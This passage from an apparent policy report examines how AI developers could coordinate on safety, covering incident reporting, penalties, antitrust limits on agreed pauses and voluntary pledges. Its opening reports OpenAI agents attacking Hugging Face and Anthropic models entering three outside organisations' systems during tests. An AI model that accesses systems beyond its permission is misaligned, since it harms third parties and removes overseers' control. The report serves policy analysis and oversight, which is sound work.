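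Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July. OpenAI says it worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. A rule that relied on developers to report such incidents would have depended on OpenAI, which did not know of its role when the attack was disclosed.

OpenAI then allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

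The scope limited the investigation more than the redactions did. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and restricted the investigation to the week of the attack. Wijk and colleagues themselves say the scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, which is longer but still excludes the warning signs in May. The public knows about those signs because OpenAI described them in its own report. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, identify several missed chances to spot the agents' activity.

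METR had said beforehand that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days on site is little time for all of that. Still, the 91-page report was the fullest public account of the incident at the time, and it exists only because OpenAI let the researchers in.

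At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. METR is investigating these incidents as well. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to the company twice. In the second letter he asked for its internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to the leadership and report it to the government and those affected. A month before its disclosure, Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework that would oblige frontier developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis.

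Another congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, told the Indian Express that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". California requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Much of what happened in 2026 would be hard to fit into that category.

A duty to report also needs its own penalty, since developers have a reason to hide incidents that they would be fined for. Suppose half of all hidden incidents are eventually discovered. The penalty for hiding an incident must be more than twice the penalty for a reported one, or developers can expect a smaller penalty by hiding it.

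### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. A few years later, the American trade association for chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care. The programme required members to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely, but it had no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

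*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

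Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot prove that membership slowed their improvement. Members may also have begun reporting their emissions more honestly, which would make their record look worse. But members started out dirtier, and dirtier companies usually have cheaper ways to improve, so members would have been expected to improve faster. The emissions data were public, so a lack of information was not the problem. Reactor operators had a similar shared reputation to protect, but their inspectors had the backing of an insurer that could refuse cover and a regulator that required it.

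### Penalties for a developer the others depend on

A penalty deters only if the developer believes someone will impose it. That is doubtful when the other signatories need the offender. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also sells it computing power.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Is it credible against a developer the others depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | The other signatories | Rarely, since they would lose its cooperation |
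| Publicity | Evaluators, staff and the press | Yes, but customers may have no good alternative |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the money | Yes, if an outsider holds it and has no discretion |
| Contractual damages | A court, after a signatory sues | Only if a signatory is willing to sue |
| Higher premiums | An insurer or a mutual | More so for an insurer than for a mutual the offender partly owns |
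| Loss of legal protection | A certifier or the government | Yes, if the decision does not rest with its rivals |
| Action over broken public promises | The Federal Trade Commission | Yes, but it depends on the agency's priorities |

Expulsion can even reward the offender. In the running example with shared residual liability, where speed brings in new income, an expelled developer gains $3bn a year instead of $1bn if the other four carry on without it. Expulsion works as a punishment only if members have something outsiders lack, such as insurance that a developer needs to operate.

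A deposit is more credible because the offender has already handed over the money. With a 25% chance of detection, each developer would have to deposit more than $8bn for each year of the agreement. The signatories would also have to specify which finding triggers forfeiture, and an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish is a poor choice to make that finding.

American courts enforce damages agreed in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. Under shared residual liability, one developer's cuts add $3bn a year to its rivals' expected costs. A clause setting damages at $8bn would look like a penalty, because it exceeds that loss to make up for undetected breaches. A deposit could meet the same objection. The signatories could instead agree to delay the offender's next release, much like the lost speed in the race model, though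 a court might hesitate to order a delay.

Losing premium discounts or legal protection deters a developer only as much as those benefits are worth, which may be well below $2bn a year in expectation. California's frontier AI law is also a weak deterrent. The state's attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework, but only up to $1m per violation, so it would take at least 8,000 violations for the penalties to reach $8bn.

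The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which can include breaking a public promise. Tom's Guide reports that the agency has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and fines follow if the company violates it, so a developer could expect to break its promise once before facing a fine. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn for violating that settlement. In the example, a $5bn fine would deter a developer only if the chance of detection were above 40%.

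Enforcement of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so loosely that nobody can show a breach. The commission may not be eager to enforce safety promises while its chair regards the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors.

Weil has argued that courts should also be able to penalize developers before a catastrophe, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond compensation for the harm done) after a near miss. The award would be proportional to the catastrophe that the developer risked. If cutting safety adds ten percentage points to the yearly chance of a near miss that victims can prove in court, the award would have to exceed $20bn to deter the developer in the example. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for actual harm. An award of that size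 would therefore normally require about $2bn of actual harm, and many near misses cause far less.

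## Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

The inspections and penalties that would make developers keep a promise would also help prove in court that they had made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It doesn't apply to a developer that decides by itself to delay a model, because that developer has made no agreement. But if five competitors agree to delay theirs, customers wait longer for better products and can't turn to a faster rival.

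### Illegal outright, or weighed

Courts read section 1 of the Sherman Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints of trade. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering why the companies made them. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output as per se illegal.

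An agreed pause could count as a restriction of output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would find that argument harder to make, since they already sell models without agreeing on release dates.

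An agreement among AI developers to pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

In the running example, if speed brings in new income and all five developers stay careful, together they give up $15bn a year and spare society $20bn of expected harm. Most of that benefit goes to people who aren't customers. A court that considered only the effect on competition would count the delayed products against a safety agreement and ignore the harm it prevented.

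Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by a failed safety test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But companies would still risk years of litigation, and private plaintiffs who win collect treble damages, or three times their loss. If customers' losses equalled the $15bn that the developers give up, treble damages would be $45bn, or $9bn for each developer. Each developer gains only $1bn a year from an agreement that all five keep, so a chance of losing in court above 11% would wipe out that gain. Antitrust defendants are also jointly and severally liable, with no right under federal law to contribution from one another, so one developer could end up paying the others' share.

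### The first lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down after Amodei published his call to pace development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the subscribers want an order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power and release dates. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons.

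The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they present Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. If a court accepts that reasoning, developers will have a reason to stop asking in public what the law allows.

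The plaintiffs still have to show that an agreement existed. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they must allege facts that suggest one, and parallel behavior alone is not enough. Several chief executives praised the same essay, but that is weak evidence that they committed to slow down. OpenAI also had its own reason to pause some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Arab48 noted three days after the filing that no court had ruled on the allegations.

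### Which parts of a scheme are risky

The ranking below is a judgment based on lawyers' analyses and on cases from other industries.

| Part of a scheme | Risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports, vulnerabilities and defences | Low | Developers might also exchange commercial plans |
| Sharing test methods and doing joint safety research | Low | The project might restrict members' other research |
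| Common safety standards | Moderate | Standards can delay or exclude a rival's product |
| Joint insurance | Moderate and unsettled | Conditions of cover can restrict what members release |
| Agreed pauses, and penalties that enforce them | High | They restrict output |
| Denying outsiders something they need | High | It may be a group boycott |

Sharing technical information has the clearest official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but less useful for agreements on release timing, training investment or the pace of development.

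ICLE, a law and economics think tank, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect attempts to copy their models. The companies did not know how much they could lawfully share. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division declined to discuss this work specifically but said that such sharing was "certainly something that we monitor".

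Companies have used safety standards to block competing products. In 1980, steel companies recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt their conduct from antitrust law. Frontier developers could misuse a safety test in the same way. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

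The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on who decides to pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each developer makes its own decision under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product.

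A mutual could claim some protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which largely exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts or coercion. Charging a careless member more looks like ordinary insurance, but if the mutual refused to cover a member until it delayed a release, that member could argue that its competitors were using insurance to restrict its output.

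Excluding a company is legally riskiest when it would be most effective as a punishment. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member is automatically illegal only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something companies need to compete.

### Joint research has partial protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, testing and production. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues over the disclosed conduct can recover only actual losses, interest and legal costs. Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

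Five developers could therefore set up a joint laboratory to invent safety tests. The government and private plaintiffs could still sue them, but they would avoid treble damages for activities they had disclosed.

The Act excludes the agreements most likely to slow a race between AI developers. It generally doesn't cover restrictions on what a venture's members sell or what other research they do, apart from narrow exceptions such as restrictions that protect the venture's own secrets. It may cover an agreement to test a model together, but not an agreement that each member will hold back its own models.

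### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

From 2000, the two agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* describes the guidelines' "safety zone", under which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of any affected market.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, their reasons were that the case law had changed and the guidelines' methods were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into new guidance, and Ferguson said that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

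The inquiry asked about topics including information sharing and algorithmic pricing, and several groups raised AI safety in their responses. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and security work. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called it a costly error to withdraw the old guidelines without replacing them.

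However, the old safety zone would not have covered a pact among the leading developers. If the five identical developers in the example made up the whole market, any two would together hold 40% of it, which exceeds both the old limit and the 25% threshold ICLE proposed for research collaborations.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

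### Do developers need a waiver?

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Amodei asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety and had already been doing so for several weeks.

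The two companies may disagree less than they appear to. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which existing law probably allows. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on limits to development, which would be much harder to defend under antitrust law.

Officials have mostly agreed with Lehane that no waiver is needed. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said in mid-September that nobody had asked. Neither man endorsed an agreement among developers to slow down, and Kanter warned against sheltering cartel-like conduct.

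Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who objected to a few "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome too, since Cohere competes with those companies.

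The industry's request seems to have grown. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### Guidance, exemption or mandate

Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption for cooperation on AI safety, but many wanted guidance. One suggested that the Justice Department promptly issue business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan, but warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under existing law, but accepted that legal uncertainty might deter some useful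 cooperation.

A third contributor objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, arguing that agencies lack the expertise and that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. Accepting safety as a justification could also lead companies to offer other social goals as excuses. This contributor still preferred guidance to an exemption, since agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. But if the decision does forbid such weighing, guidance can't make a pause lawful.

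The panel's answers are a range of legal opinion and not a survey of the profession. They also leave out much of what a developer would want to know before signing anything:

| | Agency guidance or letter | Statutory exemption | Government mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The Justice Department or the FTC | Congress | Congress |
| Does it block private lawsuits? | No, though it may persuade courts | Yes, within its terms | Largely, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
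| Could it protect a pause? | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Does it bind a developer that wants to stay out? | No | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | The agencies can change their minds | It could shelter ordinary collusion | The government must choose the right rules |

Guidance would help most with work that is probably lawful already, such as exchanging incident reports. An exemption could go further, but it would also have to override state antitrust law, since state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials decide. Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution. If a statute required every developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, the developers would have nothing to agree on, and the fifth developer in the example could not profit by refusing to join. He also thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

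A law that mandated only part of a scheme would leave the rest exposed to antitrust challenge. If Congress imposed shared residual liability on the five developers, they would be legally required to pay for a rival's catastrophe, but the safety agreements that Friedman expects them to negotiate would still be contracts between competitors. In the example, at least three rivals must act together to stop one developer from cutting safety. A law creating the pool would need to authorise this joint action or give the job to a public body.

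### European competition law

Permission under American antitrust law would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, which can include competition in technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers had avoided competing to clean emissions better than the law required.

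An agreement among AI developers to pause would be meant to increase safety, but it would also restrict technical development. The developers could seek an exemption under Article 101(3) by showing that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in the market. A pause among all the leading developers would be least likely to meet the last condition. A common testing standard that let each developer choose its own release dates would be more likely to qualify.

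## What developers have jointly promised, and what they kept

The joint pledges AI developers have signed so far largely avoid the antitrust problem because they leave each company free to choose its own release dates. Developers have promised to test their models, disclose risks and accept some outside scrutiny, but they have not promised to slow down together. The table compares four public pledges with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

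| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Does the duty depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Test models, share information about risks, protect models from theft, report publicly | Nobody named | No penalty | The first version covered only models beyond the industry's frontier |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that exceed its risk thresholds | Each company decides | No penalty | No, but some companies' frameworks measure risk against rivals |
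| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Six members by 2025 | Share research and information about threats | The members themselves | No known penalty | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor, but the accord leaves open who chooses it | No penalty | No |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Nine or ten companies | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down | Independent evaluators and national authorities | No penalty | No |

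None of the five is known to pool liability or fine its members, and none has a participation threshold. In the running example, a developer that signed any of them and then cut its safety work would still be $2bn a year better off, unless bad publicity or a regulator cost it that much.

### The 2023 commitments and a test of compliance

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) and reward outsiders who found flaws. The other commitments covered labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

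The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Read literally, it excluded a company's new model if it only matched one a rival had already released. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

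Nobody in government published a check on compliance, so academics attempted one. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on research into societal risks, for example, became four: whether a company empowers its safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers gave a company a yes only if they found documents, published by the company by the end of 2024, showing it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

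| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights. The average score was 17%. Each company was scored on three indicators, so together they earned about 8 of 48 possible points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

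These scores measure what companies publish more than what they do. A company got no credit for a safeguard it did not disclose, although only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose their security measures, since a detailed description can help a thief. The 17% score may therefore reflect secrecy as much as poor protection. Either way, rivals and the public could not tell whether most companies had kept the promise.

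Some low scores have other explanations. Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly suits them.

High scores can also mislead, because none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed a release or spent less time on testing. The developer in the running example could advance safety research while rushing out its next model, or even cut its safety work, and keep a high score. The study also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior, because they may have been doing much of what they pledged anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to future pledges publish a report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment.

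### Seoul's promise to hold back dangerous models

Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a May 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

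This is the strongest promise in the table, and a rival's conduct does not excuse breaking it. But each company sets its own thresholds, can raise any it finds inconvenient, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks, which is easier to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Progress seems to have stalled, since 12 companies had already published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). California's law now requires large developers to publish one, so some of the eight may have done so since.

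SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the 12 published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion would have scored 54%.

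| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The researchers graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, using criteria that go well beyond the Seoul text, so the median score of 18% is not the share of Seoul promises that companies kept. A company could behave carefully despite having a vague framework, or ignore an excellent one. At the time of the study on compliance reviews, only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks.

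The wording of the frameworks also determines whether anyone could prove a breach. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions weakened a commitment without a clear justification.

Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one of the five developers in the example relaxed a safeguard, each of the others could do the same without looking worse than the industry.

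Laws now give some frameworks more force. California can fine a developer for breaching its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. The code also sets criteria for the framework's contents, which leaves less room for vague promises.

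### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in 2024. xAI was not a member at the time of Wang and colleagues' study. The Forum supports safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Some members reportedly also work through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. This protects their profits as well as the public, so it is little evidence that members would police one another.

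The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, each at least 60%. The other ten companies must have averaged less than 50%. But all six members were also among the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, so the study can't separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effect of signing early, or of having more to publish about their models in the first place.

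### The White House accord

The White House accord and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are the same one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) both give its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

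President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

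1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They must also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

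Each company makes its promises separately, although the title calls the commitment joint. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of pooled liability. If one company dismissed its auditor, the others would owe nothing and have no right to make a claim.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't specify a single testing method. The news site PYMNTS points out that the companies need not publish their audit results. A developer willing to keep its promise only if its rivals kept theirs would have no reliable way to check whether they had.

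The companies have begun to bring in outsiders. Anthropic's arrangement with METR plausibly satisfies the third layer. OpenAI would need another auditor, because its four evaluators will not check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

Opinions of the accord differ. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

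The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense. Those meetings could produce the common minimum that worked well in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment. So far, the companies have agreed only on a structure for checking their controls, not on how strict those controls should be.

### The Paris call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, another group of companies and governments signed a declaration in Paris. The published versions differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are only on the Dutch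 list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra countries but not why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results.

Some of the promises are firm. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, when outsiders can see very little. But the declaration doesn't specify when a developer must use these mechanisms. The mechanisms also cover only operations within the developer's control, so they can't shut down copies that other people run from published weights.

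The wording on outside scrutiny is more cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this promise means little in a country without such standards. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, outsiders could compare developers more easily than under the White House accord.

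The signatories commit to sharing information about incidents and building early warning systems. They have not yet agreed on how to classify incidents, or whether they need a new body to handle them.

The declaration also mentions liability but gives developers no new duty to pay. In it, governments recognise that laws must clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A government could meet that aim with shared residual liability, ordinary liability or a cap that protects developers.

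BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Ramakrishnan names five frontier developers, and the next table shows which pledges they have joined.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Frontier Model Forum | Accord 2026 | Paris 2026 |
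|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All five signed the accord, which lets them keep their audit results private. Only two signed the Paris call, which asks for more disclosure and accepts oversight by national authorities. Companies may be avoiding the more demanding agreement, but politics could also explain the difference, because Trump presented the accord himself and his government did not sign in Paris.

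### Company promises that depend on rivals

The joint pledges mostly commit each company to act the same way regardless of what its rivals do. Some companies' own policies are more conditional.

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, so it would have to judge for itself whether a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy.

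Even if OpenAI kept this promise, the other developers would continue the race. In Han and colleagues' model with more than two developers, learning favours safe work when the risk is above a certain threshold. Going from five racers to four lowers that threshold only slightly, from 94% to 92%.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

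This reasoning makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding them. The reasoning makes less sense for accidents. In the running example, each developer that cuts safety adds a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, whatever the others have done.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed this policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. None of the five developers in the example has such a lead, so none would have to pause under this rule. The rule would not bind developers when the race is close, which is when they are under the most pressure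 to cut safety.

Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. But that argument equally supports a promise to pause that takes effect once rivals make the same promise. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 came closer to such a promise.

### The proposal to slow down together

Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: developers would let in embedded evaluators, developers would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which needs no agreement with rivals or antitrust waiver.

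Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". The post did not commit xAI to anything.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited Meta's decision to delay a model. The delay suggests that competition leaves some room for caution, but a company that delays a model on its own can end the delay whenever it likes, for instance when a competitor releases a better one.

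Trump continued to favour light regulation, and when he presented the accord he called for "tremendous self-regulation".

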